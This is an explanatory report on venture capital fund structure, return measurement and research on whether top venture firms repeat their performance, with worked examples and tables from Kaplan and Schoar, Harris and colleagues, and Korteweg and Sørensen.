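# Persistence of venture capital performance and the value of follow-on reserves

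## How venture funds invest and how their returns are measured

Venture capital is money that professional investors put into young private companies in exchange for shares. Most of these companies return little or nothing, and a few become worth many times what the investors paid. Venture firms, which manage this money, raise a new fund every few years. Economists and investors ask whether a firm with one good fund tends to have another, and whether a fund earns more by putting further money into companies it already holds or by buying into new ones. Grant-makers face a similar choice whenever a first grant runs out, because they must decide whether to renew it or fund someone new. Funders of AI alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend, have to make that choice without a share price to guide them.

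### The partnership and its money

A venture fund is usually a limited partnership that lasts about ten years (Korteweg and Westerfield, 2022, *Asset Allocation with Private Equity*). The venture firm is the general partner, which finds startups and decides what to buy and when to sell. The limited partners supply nearly all the money and have no say in those decisions. They are mostly large institutions such as pension funds, university endowments and insurance companies. A North American general partner typically contributes about 1 percent of the fund's money.

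The limited partners in a $100 million fund promise the money and pay it in portions when the firm calls for it. A partner that promised $10 million pays $100,000 when the firm calls $1 million for an investment. The year of the first call is the fund's vintage year, which analysts use to compare funds of the same age.

The firm charges a management fee, typically 2 percent a year of the money the limited partners have promised. For a $100 million fund, that comes to $20 million over ten years. This leaves $80 million for startups, so the investments must gain 25 percent for the limited partners to break even. Many firms lower the fee after the first four or five years, but Korteweg and Westerfield cite two studies that put lifetime fees at about 18 and 21 percent of the money promised to a venture fund.

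For simplicity, this example assumes the firm calls its money twice. The first $50 million buys $1 million stakes in forty startups and covers five years of fees. Three years later the firm calls the other $50 million, of which $10 million covers the remaining fees. The last $40 million is the follow-on reserve, the part of a fund set aside for follow-on investments, which are further investments in companies the fund already holds.

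Holding back half is an assumption, but a plausible one. According to *Follow-on investment*, a guide from Carta, which sells software and administration services to venture funds, funds raised before 2022 typically invested 47 to 60 percent of their capital in the first two years. The remaining 40 to 53 percent also had to cover running costs and new investments, so it is at best an upper limit on the reserve for follow-on investments.

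### Rounds, dilution and the pro rata right

Startups raise money in rounds. The first substantial one is usually the seed round, followed by Series A, Series B and so on if the company does well. In each round the company creates new shares and sells them. Existing shareholders who do not buy then own a smaller percentage of the company, which investors call dilution.

One of the forty startups makes payroll software. In its seed round it sells 2 million new shares at $1, the fund buys half of them, and the fund then owns 1 million of the 10 million shares in existence. The next two rounds go well:

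| Round | Price per share | New shares | Total shares | Fund's stake if it bought only at seed | Cost of holding the stake at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | $1 | 2,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10% | $1,000,000 |
| Series A | $3 | 2,500,000 | 12,500,000 | 8% | $750,000 |
| Series B | $8 | 3,125,000 | 15,625,000 | 6.4% | $2,500,000 |

A fund's stake can gain value even as its percentage shrinks. The fund paid $1 million for 10 percent of the company, and at the Series B price its 6.4 percent is worth $8 million.

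To stay at 10 percent, the fund must buy a tenth of each new round. Its seed contract probably gives it a pro rata right, which lets an investor buy enough of a new round to keep its percentage of the company. Carta stresses that this is not an obligation, and the firm may let the right lapse if the price looks too high or the company too weak. Using the right twice costs $3.25 million, more than three times the first cheque, because the share price has risen. The price step-up, which is the later share price divided by the price the investor first paid, is 3 at Series A and 8 at Series B.

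In the tenth year a larger company buys the startup for $500 million, or $32 a share. (Real startups would have issued more shares by then, to employees and in later rounds.) The fund's seed shares bring in $32 million, 32 times their cost. The shares it bought from its reserve bring in another $18 million, about 5.5 times their cost. Follow-on shares in a rising company always return a lower multiple than the seed shares because they are bought at a higher price. The fund could no longer buy at the seed price, so the fair comparison is with what the $3.25 million would have earned in startups new to the fund.

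### Paying out

This fund sells its holdings for $60 million in the sixth year and $165 million in the tenth. The limited partners, who have paid in $100 million, receive all of the first $60 million. Once they have their money back, the firm takes a share of the profit, called carried interest, which is most often 20 percent. Roughly half of venture funds also have a hurdle, a return of usually 8 percent a year that the limited partners must earn before the firm takes any profit. The firm then normally takes a larger share until it has its full 20 percent of the profit. This fund's profit is $125 million, so the firm receives $25 million and the limited partners receive $200 million in total.

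In practice, some investments are sold after two or three years, and many funds run past their tenth year. The firm can often extend a fund by a year or two on its own, but needs the limited partners' consent for more. Korteweg and Westerfield note that such extensions have become more common in venture capital, where selling an early-stage investment can now take over a decade.

Very few of the forty companies would produce most of that $225 million. *Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) cites a case from *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) in which about 8 percent of investments produced about 55 percent of gross returns, meaning returns before fees. The figures come from the records of one anonymous, successful venture firm that had invested more than $1 billion over a decade, though they are sometimes mistaken for those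 of a single fund. About 60 percent of the firm's investments lost money, and about 10 percent returned more than five times the amount invested.

Because one firm's results may not be representative, Kerr and colleagues also looked at every American startup that received a first early-stage venture round between 1985 and 2009. About 55 percent closed at a loss, while the 6 percent that returned more than five times the money invested produced about half of all gross returns. Kerr and colleagues had to estimate the sale value of many companies. For instance, they assumed 1.5 times cost when the buyer had not published the price. They report that the pattern holds under a wide range of other assumptions.

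If 8 percent of the hypothetical fund's forty companies produce 55 percent of its proceeds, three companies bring in about $124 million and the other thirty-seven bring in about $101 million. Without those three, the limited partners would get back roughly what they paid in after ten years.

### Multiple, internal rate of return and PME

Investors measure a fund's return in three ways, and limited partners calculate all three after fees and profit share. The multiple is the value returned divided by the money paid in. The internal rate of return (IRR) is the yearly interest rate at which a bank account would end at exactly zero if the limited partners deposited what they paid into the fund and withdrew what they received, on the same dates. The public market equivalent (PME) compares the fund with a stock index. *Private Equity Performance* (Kaplan and Schoar, 2005) uses it to compare limited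 partners' results with what they would have earned by putting the same cash into the S&P 500 on the same dates.

A PME is the sum of all receipts divided by the sum of all payments, with each first grown to the end date at the index's rate of return. The table shows this calculation for the invented fund, in millions of dollars, using an invented index that rises from 100 to 250.

| Year | Paid in | Received | Index | Payment carried to year 10 | Receipt carried to year 10 |
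|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | | 100 | 125 | |
| 3 | 50 | | 125 | 100 | |
| 6 | | 60 | 160 | | 93.75 |
| 10 | | 140 | 250 | | 140 |
| Total | 100 | 200 | | 225 | 233.75 |

The multiple is 200 divided by 100, or 2.0, and the IRR is about 10 percent a year. The PME is 233.75 divided by 225, or 1.04. The limited partners doubled their money but ended only 4 percent ahead of an index fund, which they could have sold on any working day. If the index had stood at 100, 100, 110 and 150 on the same four dates, the multiple and the IRR would be unchanged, but the PME would be 1.48.

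IRR and public market equivalent (PME) have differed widely in actual markets. In an example from Kaplan and Schoar, $50 million invested in March 1997 became $100 million by March 2000. The IRR was 26 percent, but the PME was 0.97 because the S&P 500 slightly more than doubled. Over the next three years, a $50 million investment that returned $50 million had an IRR of zero but a PME of 1.69 because the index fell.

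PME assumes that a fund is exactly as sensitive to the stock market as the index is, but venture investments are probably more sensitive. Harris, Jenkinson and Kaplan (2012), in *Private Equity Performance*, cite estimates that venture investments move about two and a half times as much as the market. When they compared venture funds with a hypothetical investment earning twice the S&P 500's return, the average fund's PME fell from 1.21 to 1.07. Sorensen and Jagannathan (2013), in *The Public Market Equivalent and Private Equity Performance*, proved that PME is nevertheless valid whatever the fund's risk, provided that the investor's whole wealth earns the market return and the investor values equal percentage gains equally (log utility). A pension fund may not meet these conditions.

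Average returns also depend on the data source. *Has persistence persisted in private equity?* (Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2023) reports an average IRR of about 16 percent, a multiple of 2.36 and a PME of 1.29 for 1,408 American venture funds with vintage years from 1984 to 2015. Its data come from Burgiss, whose software limited partners use for their own bookkeeping. Korteweg and Westerfield, using the commercial database Preqin and a longer span of years, report an average multiple of 1.89 and a PME of 0.96. Preqin relies heavily on filings by public pension funds, so it may lack some strong funds that have no such investors. The median multiple in its data is only 1.38, which means a minority of very good funds pulls up the average.

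### Ranking funds of the same age

Venture returns vary so much by vintage year that comparing funds from different years is misleading. In the Burgiss data, the average 1996 fund returned 6.68 times the money its limited partners had paid in, while the average 2000 fund returned 0.92 times, a loss. The invented fund, at 2.0, would be far below average among the 1996 funds and well above average among the 2000 funds. Researchers therefore rank each fund only against others of its vintage year and call those in the best quarter top-quartile funds.

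Funds labelled "top quartile" can have very different returns. Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance* (2026) reports that, at the end of 2025, funds of the 2019 vintage on its platform had a multiple of 1.02 at the 25th percentile, 1.33 at the median, 1.9 at the 75th percentile and 3.01 at the 90th. The multiple of a fund that just made the top quartile was therefore closer to the 25th percentile's than to the 90th's.

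Firms can also choose which database to compare their funds with. One general partner told a researcher on the 2012 study that his firm routinely used Venture Economics because the returns in it were lower. Among buyout funds, which buy established companies largely with borrowed money, the median fund in other databases beat Venture Economics' top-quartile cut-off in about a fifth of vintage years. A firm's claim that its fund is top-quartile therefore means little unless it names the database, the measure and the date.

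The date matters because a fund's multiple is an estimate for most of the fund's life. A fund's interim value is the cash it has paid out plus the firm's valuation of the shares it still holds, while its final value is only the cash paid out. Just before its second capital call, the example fund has received $50 million and spent $6 million on fees. If its forty stakes are valued at cost and $4 million is left in the bank, its multiple is 0.88. The payroll startup's Series A then triples the value of the seed shares, which adds $2 million to the fund's estimated value, though the limited partners have not yet received any cash.

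Recent funds have been recovering on paper. Carta's *VC Fund Performance* (2026), which covers 2,775 mostly small funds, shows that the median multiple rose over six quarters for every vintage from 2017 to 2024. But fewer than a fifth of the 2017 and 2018 funds had returned as much cash as their limited partners had paid in. AngelList, which like Carta sells services to funds, reports in *Fund benchmarks a mid year 2026 refresh* (2026) that the median 2017 fund had returned 34 cents in cash for each dollar paid in, and the median 2019 fund 15 cents.

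American accounting rules now require firms to estimate the fair value of their holdings every quarter. Harris and colleagues cite research on the Burgiss data which found that, after a fund's first few years, these estimates came close to the value of the cash that followed. But limited partners have to rely on them early, because a firm usually starts raising its next fund two or three years into the current one, when it has sold almost nothing. Harris and colleagues found that interim results at that point were only moderately correlated with final ones, and that firms tended to put off raising money while their interim results were poor.

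## Whether top venture funds repeat their performance

A venture firm usually asks limited partners to back its next fund based on how its last one performed. This makes sense only if performance persists, so that a firm with one good fund tends to have another. Funds that trade listed shares show almost no persistence beyond what chance would produce, according to Swedroe's *Predicting Outperformance in Private Assets*. Venture capital appears to show more, and most research on it starts from Kaplan and Schoar.

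### The first results and their flawed data

Kaplan and Schoar found that venture firms' returns after fees persisted strongly from one fund to the next. They used Venture Economics records of 577 venture funds that had started investing by the mid-1990s, and so had sold most of their holdings by the time of the study. They sorted the funds into thirds by performance and checked which third each firm's next fund fell into. They also ran regressions to estimate how much of the difference in performance between two firms' earlier funds reappeared in their later ones.

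Six years later Rüdiger Stucke, then at the University of Oxford, found that Venture Economics had stopped updating many funds from about 2001 but had kept them in its averages. Harris, Jenkinson and Kaplan (2012) explain that the database recorded no new cash flows for these funds and carried their last estimated value forward each quarter. Their IRRs fell over time because the same money seemed to arrive later. Thomson Reuters, which owned the database, replied that Stucke had relied on false assumptions and had never contacted the company to check basic facts (aiCIO, *After Virulent Attack, Thomson Reuters Defends Popular PE, Venture Capital Database*, 2011). Harris, Jenkinson and Kaplan confirmed his finding when they compared four databases.

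The fault made returns look too low, especially for buyout funds. Its effect on persistence is harder to predict. If updates stopped for funds at random, the errors would have hidden some of the link between a firm's successive funds, but if they stopped for all of a firm's funds at once, those funds would have looked poor together and the link would have seemed stronger than it was. The effect was probably limited, since most of the funds in the study had little left to sell by 2001, but only a new test on better data could show how much the fault changed the result.

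### Ranking funds with hindsight

Harris and colleagues, including Kaplan and Stucke, published that test in 2023, using Burgiss data through the end of 2020. Kaplan had consulted for venture firms and limited partners, and Stucke by then worked for the buyout firm Warburg Pincus.

Of the 1,408 venture funds in the sample, 765 have a known predecessor and 310 are first-time funds. The other 333 are later funds whose predecessor is missing because no limited partner in the data had invested in it. Harris and colleagues treated each line of funds separately, so they compared a Sequoia Growth fund with the previous Sequoia Growth fund, not with one from Sequoia's original line.

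They ranked every fund by PME against others of its vintage year and then looked up the rank of its predecessor. Without persistence, every row of the table below would look much the same, with about a quarter of the funds in each column. (The 765 funds did slightly better than the rest of the sample, so 27 percent of them reached the top quartile.)

| Predecessor's final quartile | Number of funds | Next fund in top quartile | Second | Third | Bottom | Average PME of next fund |
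|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 237 | 45.1% | 23.6% | 19.0% | 12.2% | 2.22 |
| Second | 216 | 25.5% | 26.4% | 31.0% | 17.1% | 1.25 |
| Third | 187 | 16.6% | 32.1% | 30.5% | 20.9% | 1.05 |
| Bottom | 125 | 10% | 20% | 26% | 44% | 0.75 |
| None (first-time fund) | 310 | 27.1% | 24.8% | 21.0% | 27.1% | 1.35 |
| Not in the data | 333 | 14.4% | 26.1% | 28.8% | 30.6% | 0.95 |

Venture firms with a top-quartile fund had another one 45.1 percent of the time, and firms with a bottom-quartile fund had another bottom-quartile fund 44 percent of the time. Limited partners in the fund after a top-quartile fund ended on average with more than twice what they would have had from the S&P 500, while those in the fund after a bottom-quartile fund ended with a quarter less than the index. The repeat rate for top-quartile firms changed little, from 46.2 percent among funds raised before 2001 to 44.4 percent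 afterwards, but the average public market equivalent (PME) of their next fund fell from 2.78 to 1.86.

For the newest funds in this table, the "final" results rest mostly on estimates. The 2013 to 2015 vintages had paid out less than 30 percent of their value by the end of 2020, and the firms themselves estimated the rest. A firm that values its companies optimistically may do so in two funds at once, which would look like persistence. However, leaving out the vintages after 2012 gave similar results, so optimistic valuations cannot explain much of the pattern.

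### What limited partners knew at the time

Limited partners could not have used that table to choose a fund, because a firm raises its next fund when the current one has sold almost none of its investments. The hypothetical fund, for example, still showed a small paper loss after three years, when its payroll startup had not yet raised a Series A.

Harris and colleagues therefore ranked each firm's previous fund again, using its results two quarters before the next fund first called money from investors. Funds report about a quarter late, so these were the newest figures an investor would have had one quarter before that first call. Moving the date by a quarter either way did not change the findings.

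| Predecessor's quartile when the next fund was raised | Number of funds | Next fund in top quartile | Second | Third | Bottom | Average PME of next fund | Average PME, funds raised after 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 266 | 33.5% | 24.1% | 24.8% | 17.7% | 1.81 | 1.37 |
| Second | 240 | 28.3% | 28.8% | 23.8% | 19.2% | 1.38 | 1.29 |
| Third | 177 | 19.2% | 23.7% | 31.1% | 26.0% | 1.08 | 1.19 |
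| Bottom | 82 | 18.3% | 28.0% | 28.0% | 25.6% | 1.01 | 1.05 |

Persistence remains, but it is much weaker. When a firm's previous fund looked top-quartile during fundraising, its next fund was top-quartile 33.5 percent of the time, and 30.4 percent of the time after 2000. The next fund's average PME was 1.81 if the previous fund looked top-quartile and 1.01 if it looked bottom-quartile. For funds raised after 2000, the averages were 1.37 and 1.05. The post-2000 difference between the top and bottom quartiles is statistically significant, but a joint test across all four quartiles is not.

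Interim and final rankings differ because funds move up or down as they sell their companies. Of the buyout funds that were in the top quartile when their firm raised its next fund, only 54 percent finished there, and Harris and colleagues report a similar pattern for venture funds. They also cite *Informational Holdup and Performance Persistence in Venture Capital* (Hochberg, Ljungqvist and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2014), which studied venture funds raised between 1980 and 2002. It also found that interim results predicted the next fund's performance, but that final results predicted it far better.

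The averages in Harris and colleagues' study also show how useful the interim figures were to investors. The table below compares all funds with a known predecessor to those whose predecessor ranked in the top quartile, based on either its final performance or its performance when the firm was raising the next fund.

| Funds raised | Average PME, all funds with a known predecessor | After a predecessor that finished in the top quartile | After a predecessor that was in the top quartile at fundraising |
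|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2001 | 1.64 | 2.78 | 2.56 |
| After 2000 | 1.27 | 1.86 | 1.37 |

Before 2001, an investor who backed every firm that looked top-quartile would have earned a public market equivalent (PME) 0.92 higher than the average fund's, about four fifths of the gain possible with perfect foresight. After 2000, the gain was 0.10, about a sixth of what was possible. That would still have left the investor with about 8 percent more money than backing all the firms equally. But this assumes that every fund would have accepted the investor's money, and the most sought-after funds often turn new investors away.

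### How much of a lead carries over

Quartiles treat a fund that barely made the top group like one that returned ten times its money. Harris and colleagues therefore also ran a regression on the PMEs themselves. They used logarithms, because a few funds have enormous PMEs that would otherwise dominate the result. In simplified form, the equation is:

log(PME of next fund) = constant + 0.345 × log(PME of previous fund at fundraising)

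The full version also adjusts for the vintage years of both funds. Because the equation is in logarithms, the coefficient acts as an exponent on the ratio between two firms' PMEs. Suppose one firm's last fund had a PME of 2 when it raised its next fund, and another's had a PME of 1. The equation predicts that the first firm's next fund will have a PME 27 percent higher than the second's, since 2 to the power of 0.345 is 1.27. If the second firm can expect a PME of 1.1, the first can expect about 1.4.

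The estimate has a standard error of 0.08, so the data are compatible with anything from about 14 to 42 percent. The coefficient was almost the same for funds raised before 2001 (0.342) and after 2000 (0.349), although the quartile results were weaker after 2000. The coefficient measures how much of a given lead carries over, while the gap between quartiles also depends on the size of the initial leads. Returns bunched closer together after 2000, so the same rate of carry-over produced smaller differences between quartiles.

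Successive funds of a venture firm sometimes hold shares in the same company, so a single success can lift both funds and look like persistence. To limit this effect, Harris and colleagues compared each fund with the one two places before it, which is much less likely to share a company with it. The older fund has also sold more of its holdings by then, so its results are more reliable. The coefficient was 0.229 across 494 funds, and it remained significant both before 2001 and after 2000.

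If each fund's result affected only the next one, the link across two funds would be about 0.12 (0.345 squared), which is lower than that figure. The gap is consistent with a lasting difference between firms that each fund's results only partly reveal, though better measurement of the older fund probably explains some of it. The lasting difference need not be skill, which is harder to separate from luck.

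### Firms that drop out and firms that start

The data cover only firms that raised another fund. Among the 765 funds with a known predecessor, 237 followed a fund that finished in the top quartile and only 125 followed one that finished in the bottom quartile. Many weak firms had stopped or lost the limited partners in the Burgiss sample. Kaplan and Schoar had already found that better-performing firms were more likely to raise another fund.

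Only 82 of the 765 funds, or 11 percent, were raised while the firm's previous fund ranked in the bottom quartile, and about a third were raised while it ranked below the median. But 125 of the previous funds finished in the bottom quartile, so at least 43 of them had ranked higher when the firm was raising its next fund. Firms may wait to raise money until their performance looks good, or limited partners may turn down firms whose performance looks bad, but Harris and colleagues could not tell which.

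Limited partners rarely get the chance to reject a firm that is visibly doing badly. Weak firms that raise money despite poor figures are probably the more promising ones, because their investors may know something the figures leave out. If so, the bottom rows of both tables make weak firms overall look better than they are.

First-time funds raised after 2000 had an average PME of 1.45, compared with 1.37 for funds whose predecessor appeared to be in the top quartile when they were raised. The difference is not statistically significant, but it goes against the common view that established firms see the best startups. Harris and colleagues suggest that many first-time funds belong to experienced investors who left established firms and took their reputation and contacts with them. First-time funds also include the first fund of any new line at an existing firm.

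The performance of first-time funds varied widely around their average. After 2000, 29.5 percent of them reached the top quartile and 30.8 percent ended in the bottom quartile. For funds whose predecessor appeared to be in the top quartile, the shares were 30.4 and 18.5 percent. First-time funds were therefore about as likely to reach the top quartile but much more likely to end in the bottom one, so an investor who could afford only two or three funds took a larger risk with new firms. The data also include only first-time funds that large institutions agreed to back, so the average may not hold for new funds in general.

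### Why buyout funds differ

Harris and colleagues ran the same tests on 929 American buyout funds, 507 of them with a known predecessor, and found much less persistence.

| | Venture funds | Buyout funds |
|---|---|---|
| Top-quartile firms that repeated, by final results | 45.1% | 35.4% |
| Top-quartile firms that repeated, by results at fundraising | 33.5% | 26.5% |
| The same, funds raised after 2000 | 30.4% | 24.0% |
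| Average PME after a top-quartile and a bottom-quartile predecessor at fundraising, after 2000 | 1.37 and 1.05 | 1.17 and 1.18 |
| Regression coefficient, all years | 0.345 | −0.043 (not significant) |

After 2000, a buyout firm's interim ranking did not help investors predict how its next fund would perform. Weak buyout firms tended to stay weak when ranked by final results, with 40.7 percent of bottom-quartile firms ranking there again. But investors could not have known those results when deciding whether to invest in the next fund.

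Harris and colleagues offer only tentative reasons why performance has persisted more in venture capital than in buyouts. Buyout firms may have copied one another's methods until few had an edge, while the skills and contacts behind good venture investing may be harder to copy. Venture firms have also been more restrained about how much money they raise, which matters because successful managers tend to attract more money than they can invest well.

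A venture firm that beats its rivals could raise its fees or fund size until its limited partners did no better than they would elsewhere, and persistence after fees would then vanish. Hochberg and colleagues attribute firms' restraint to what they call informational holdup. A firm's current limited partners learn things about its skill that outsiders cannot see in the returns. If they decline to back the next fund, outsiders take this as a sign of low skill and stay away too. The firm therefore needs its current investors and cannot raise its fees in line with its performance, so those investors keep some of the gains.

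### When a firm raises a much larger fund

Investors often worry that a successful firm will raise too much money and perform worse. Kaplan and Schoar found that better-performing firms raised larger funds, but that the very best grew proportionally less than average performers. The top firms could probably have raised more but chose not to.

To test whether growth hurt returns, Harris and colleagues added two indicators to their regression, one for funds more than 50 percent larger than their predecessor and one for funds more than twice as large. Both apply to a fund that more than doubled. For venture funds, neither indicator was significant across all years, but both were in the period before 2001, with coefficients of −0.255 and −0.229. Together these imply that a fund more than twice as large as its predecessor had a PME about 38 percent lower than a fund that had grown by less than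 half, given the same earlier performance and vintage years.

The 85 venture funds raised before 2001 that were more than twice the size of their predecessors had a simple average PME of 0.80, against 1.64 for all 305 funds from that period with a known predecessor. Harris and colleagues call this weak evidence of a size effect and link it to firms that grew too fast during the dot-com boom.

The pattern disappeared after 2000. The 45 venture funds that more than doubled in size had an average PME of 1.54, against 1.27 for all funds with a known predecessor, although the effect was not significant in the regression. Only 10 percent of the later funds had more than doubled, compared with about 28 percent of the earlier ones. The firms that still did so may have been those with the best reasons to grow, so the results do not show that any firm could have doubled its fund safely.

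Large venture funds do not necessarily perform badly. Harris, Jenkinson and Kaplan found in 2012 that the smallest quarter of venture funds performed worse than the other three quarters, which did about equally well. The total amount investors had committed to venture capital mattered more than fund size. Funds did worse when that total was higher, which suggests that a crowded market may hurt a firm even if its own fund stays the same size.

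### Newer data and other countries

Research since 2023 has mostly confirmed the gap between final and interim results. In *Chasing Shadows*, Han, Klein and colleagues (2026) found that managers' final performance persists, but that investors who choose managers by their current figures may not beat a portfolio with equal amounts in every fund. They recommend spreading money across funds and vintage years. This advice suits their employer, PIMCO, which sells diversified funds, but it is also consistent with the small gain in the Burgiss data after 2000. Swedroe, summarising a 2025 version of the study, reports that it used Preqin data from 1985 to 2024 and found strong persistence in venture capital. He advises investors to judge firms by funds that have paid out most of their money.

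There is little evidence from outside the United States. *Evaluating Persistence in Fund Performance* (Carmean and Akers, 2023) uses a worldwide sample of funds at least eight years old, but its tables pool all countries, so they do not show whether firms elsewhere repeat their results as often as American ones. The data came from PitchBook, which employed Carmean and Akers, sells fund data, and had just launched a system for scoring managers.

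Carmean and Akers ranked each firm by the average score of up to five earlier funds, as known when it raised the next one. Among 190 venture funds, top-quartile firms repeated 41.7 percent of the time, which is higher than in the Burgiss data. But the top quartile had only about 48 funds, 20 of which repeated, so the rate could easily be off by 14 percentage points in either direction. When they used the latest results and only one earlier fund, for 462 funds, the repeat rate was 34.8 percent. Bottom-quartile firms stayed at the bottom 42.2 percent of the time, close to the 44 percent that Harris and colleagues found.

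In Carmean and Akers's regression, firms that ranked in the top quartile when they raised their next fund went on to earn an IRR on that fund about 1.7 percentage points higher than firms in the middle half, and about 4.6 points higher than firms in the bottom quartile. They call persistence in venture capital weak but statistically significant. They also show that early figures mislead. Across all the types of fund they studied, the earlier fund was on average 3.5 years old when the firm raised its next one, and the earlier fund's IRR later moved by an average of 13.9 percentage points.

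Nobody can yet run these tests properly on funds from the past decade. *Q1 2025 VC Fund Performance report* (Walker, Young and Dowd, 2025), which drew on more than 2,500 funds that use Carta's software, found that nearly all venture funds formed between 2017 and 2024 were still managing their companies in mid-2025, and most had yet to make their first successful sale. Paper returns already differ widely. In early 2026, Carta put the best tenth of funds above an IRR of 20 percent in every vintage from 2017 to 2024 except 2021, while the 75th percentile was no higher than 15.5 percent in any of them. Ranking firms on these figures would mean comparing estimates.

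## Separating skill from luck in fund returns

Even after a fund has sold all its investments, its return doesn't show how much was due to skill and how much to luck. A venture firm may have reached the top quartile because it chooses startups well, or because a buyer overpaid for one of its forty companies at the height of a boom. Only the first is likely to help its next fund. *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance* (Korteweg and Sørensen, 2017) estimates how much of the difference between funds comes from lasting differences between firms and how much from luck.

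### Why a correlation between funds does not measure skill

Suppose a regression on the previous fund's return has a coefficient of 0.3, and a firm's last fund beat its peers by 20 percentage points a year. The regression then predicts a 6-point lead for the next fund, whether the 20 points came from skill or luck. Korteweg and Sørensen explain in a 2014 draft of their study that this treats a mediocre firm with one lucky fund as skilled and a skilled firm with one unlucky fund as unskilled. The predicted lead also fades fast, to 1.8 points for the following fund and 0.5 for the one after. Because the equation implies that every firm becomes average in the long run, it cannot represent a firm with a permanent advantage.

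Counting how often top-quartile firms repeat has a different weakness, because differences in risk can raise the repeat rate even when no firm has skill. The draft illustrates this with coins. Half the firms flip a dime for each fund and gain or lose 10 percent, and the other half flip a quarter and gain or lose 25 percent. The lucky quarter-flippers fill the top quartile, and half of them land there again with their next fund. That is twice the rate expected if all funds were alike, yet every firm has an expected return of zero. In this example, the other half of the top firms fall to the bottom quartile, whereas only 12 percent of top-quartile venture firms did so in the data of Harris and colleagues. But some venture firms do take more risk than others, and this could account for part of a high repeat rate.

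Successive funds also overlap in time, so they share market conditions and sometimes startups. A firm that raised funds in 1996 and 1999 would have run both until about 2005. If it favoured internet companies, the boom would have helped both funds and the crash would have hurt both, even if the firm had no skill. Korteweg and Sørensen call the resulting correlation spurious persistence because it does not help predict the returns of a fund the firm raises in 2010.

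They checked how much the overlap matters by running the ordinary regression twice on venture and buyout funds together. With each firm's latest earlier fund as the predictor, the coefficient was 0.162 across 673 funds. With only non-overlapping earlier funds, it fell to 0.065 across 207 funds, not statistically distinguishable from zero. The second sample is too small to prove that persistence had vanished, and the margin of error around 0.065 includes 0.162.

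### Sixty firms with two investments each

Korteweg and Sørensen introduce a different approach with an example. Sixty firms each make two investments, and half of the 120 investments succeed. If every investment had a 50 percent chance of success, about 15 firms would have no successes, 30 would have one and 15 would have two. Suppose instead that each group has 20 firms. Too many firms are then at the extremes for chance alone to explain, so some firms must have better odds than others.

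An even split like this would occur if firms' chances of success were spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. Researchers can therefore measure how much firms differ without knowing which ones are good. A firm with two successes has only a 70 percent chance of being in the best third. Its next investment has a 75 percent chance of success, compared with 83 percent for firms that really are in the best third.

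Differences between firms' records overstate the differences in their skill because the records also reflect luck. Taking each firm's record as its skill would assign chances of 0, 50 or 100 percent to the three groups, and these figures have twice the variance of the firms' true chances.

### The three parts of a fund's return

The full model applies the same reasoning to fund returns. Korteweg and Sørensen convert each fund's yearly IRR after fees into a total over an assumed ten-year life, using logarithms so that yearly returns add up: y = 10 × ln(1 + IRR). They then write the total as

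y = benchmark + sum over ten years of (γ + η) + ε

The benchmark is the average result for funds of that vintage year. A simpler version of the model uses one average for all years. The other terms describe how the fund differs from it:

- γ (gamma) is the firm's lasting effect. It is the same in every year and for every fund the firm raises.
- η (eta) is a shock that hits the firm in one calendar year and affects all the funds it is running at the time. A bet on internet companies across two funds would show up here.
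- ε (epsilon) is everything particular to one fund. Korteweg and Sørensen treat it as luck, though it would also include a talented partner who stayed for only one fund.

The variance of fund returns, a measure of how widely they spread, then splits into three parts:

variance of y = 100 × variance of γ + 10 × variance of η + variance of ε

The multipliers differ because γ is the same number added ten times, and multiplying a number by 10 multiplies its variance by 100. The ten yearly shocks are independent and partly cancel, so their variances simply add. For two funds of the same firm that overlap for N years, the covariance, which measures how far their results move together, is

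covariance = 100 × variance of γ + N × variance of η

This second equation makes it possible to tell the terms apart. Funds that never overlap can resemble each other only through γ. If pairs that overlap for more years resemble each other more closely, the extra resemblance measures η, and the remaining variance comes from ε.

The data come from Preqin and cover 1,924 funds raised between 1969 and 2001 that had sold all their holdings, so the results do not rely on firms' own valuations. Of these, 842 were venture funds, run by 409 firms. The median venture firm had only one fund in the sample. Firms with one fund cannot show persistence on their own, but they help to show how widely returns vary. A regression on the previous fund would have dropped these firms, which tend to be weaker.

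The table shows the estimates from the version that compares funds within vintage years.

| Source of variance | Venture funds | Share | Buyout funds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting firm effect | 0.309 | 5% | 0.316 | 14% |
| Shared shocks in overlapping years | 0.386 | 6% | 0.432 | 19% |
| Particular to one fund | 5.426 | 89% | 1.505 | 67% |
| Total | 6.120 | 100% | 2.253 | 100% |

Lasting effects are about the same size in venture capital as in buyouts, but luck causes more than three times as much variation in venture fund returns. In the simpler version of the model, lasting effects account for an even smaller share of the variation in venture returns, at 3.5 percent.

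That share is small, but it matters to investors. A venture firm at the 75th percentile of γ has an expected return 6.6 to 7.4 percentage points a year higher than a firm at the 25th, depending on the version. Korteweg and Sørensen estimate this gap at 7 to 8 points a year across venture, buyout and other private funds. For venture, the gap between the median firm in the top quarter and the median firm in the bottom quarter is 11 to 13 points. An investor could earn these differences only by knowing each firm's γ.

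It takes many funds to judge a venture firm's skill from its past returns. Korteweg and Sørensen used their estimates to simulate firms and measured how often those with top-quartile average returns also had top-quartile skill (γ). The probability was 37 percent after five venture funds, compared with 25 percent for firms chosen at random, and 53 percent after fifty funds, far more than any firm has raised. They conclude that an investor needs to see at least 25 past funds to identify a top venture firm with reasonable certainty, but about 95 percent of the venture firms in their sample had raised five or fewer.

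Results were more informative for some kinds of venture fund. The lasting share was 11 percent among funds below the median size and 5 percent among larger ones. It was 14 percent for late-stage funds but only 2 percent for early-stage funds, whose investors therefore learn the least from a firm's record. The share also fell from 11 percent for funds raised before 1997 to 4 percent for later ones, many of which went through the dot-com crash.

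### How firm the estimates are

The evidence that a lasting firm effect exists is stronger than the evidence for its exact size. Korteweg and Sørensen found that their model fit the data worse without the firm effect, γ, but fit venture funds better without the shared shocks, so the share of persistence that comes from overlap is uncertain. They estimate that overlap accounts for 44 percent of the covariance between a firm's successive funds, averaged over fund types and versions of the model. For venture funds in the version without shared shocks, the gap between the 75th and 25th percentiles shrinks to about 5.4 points a year.

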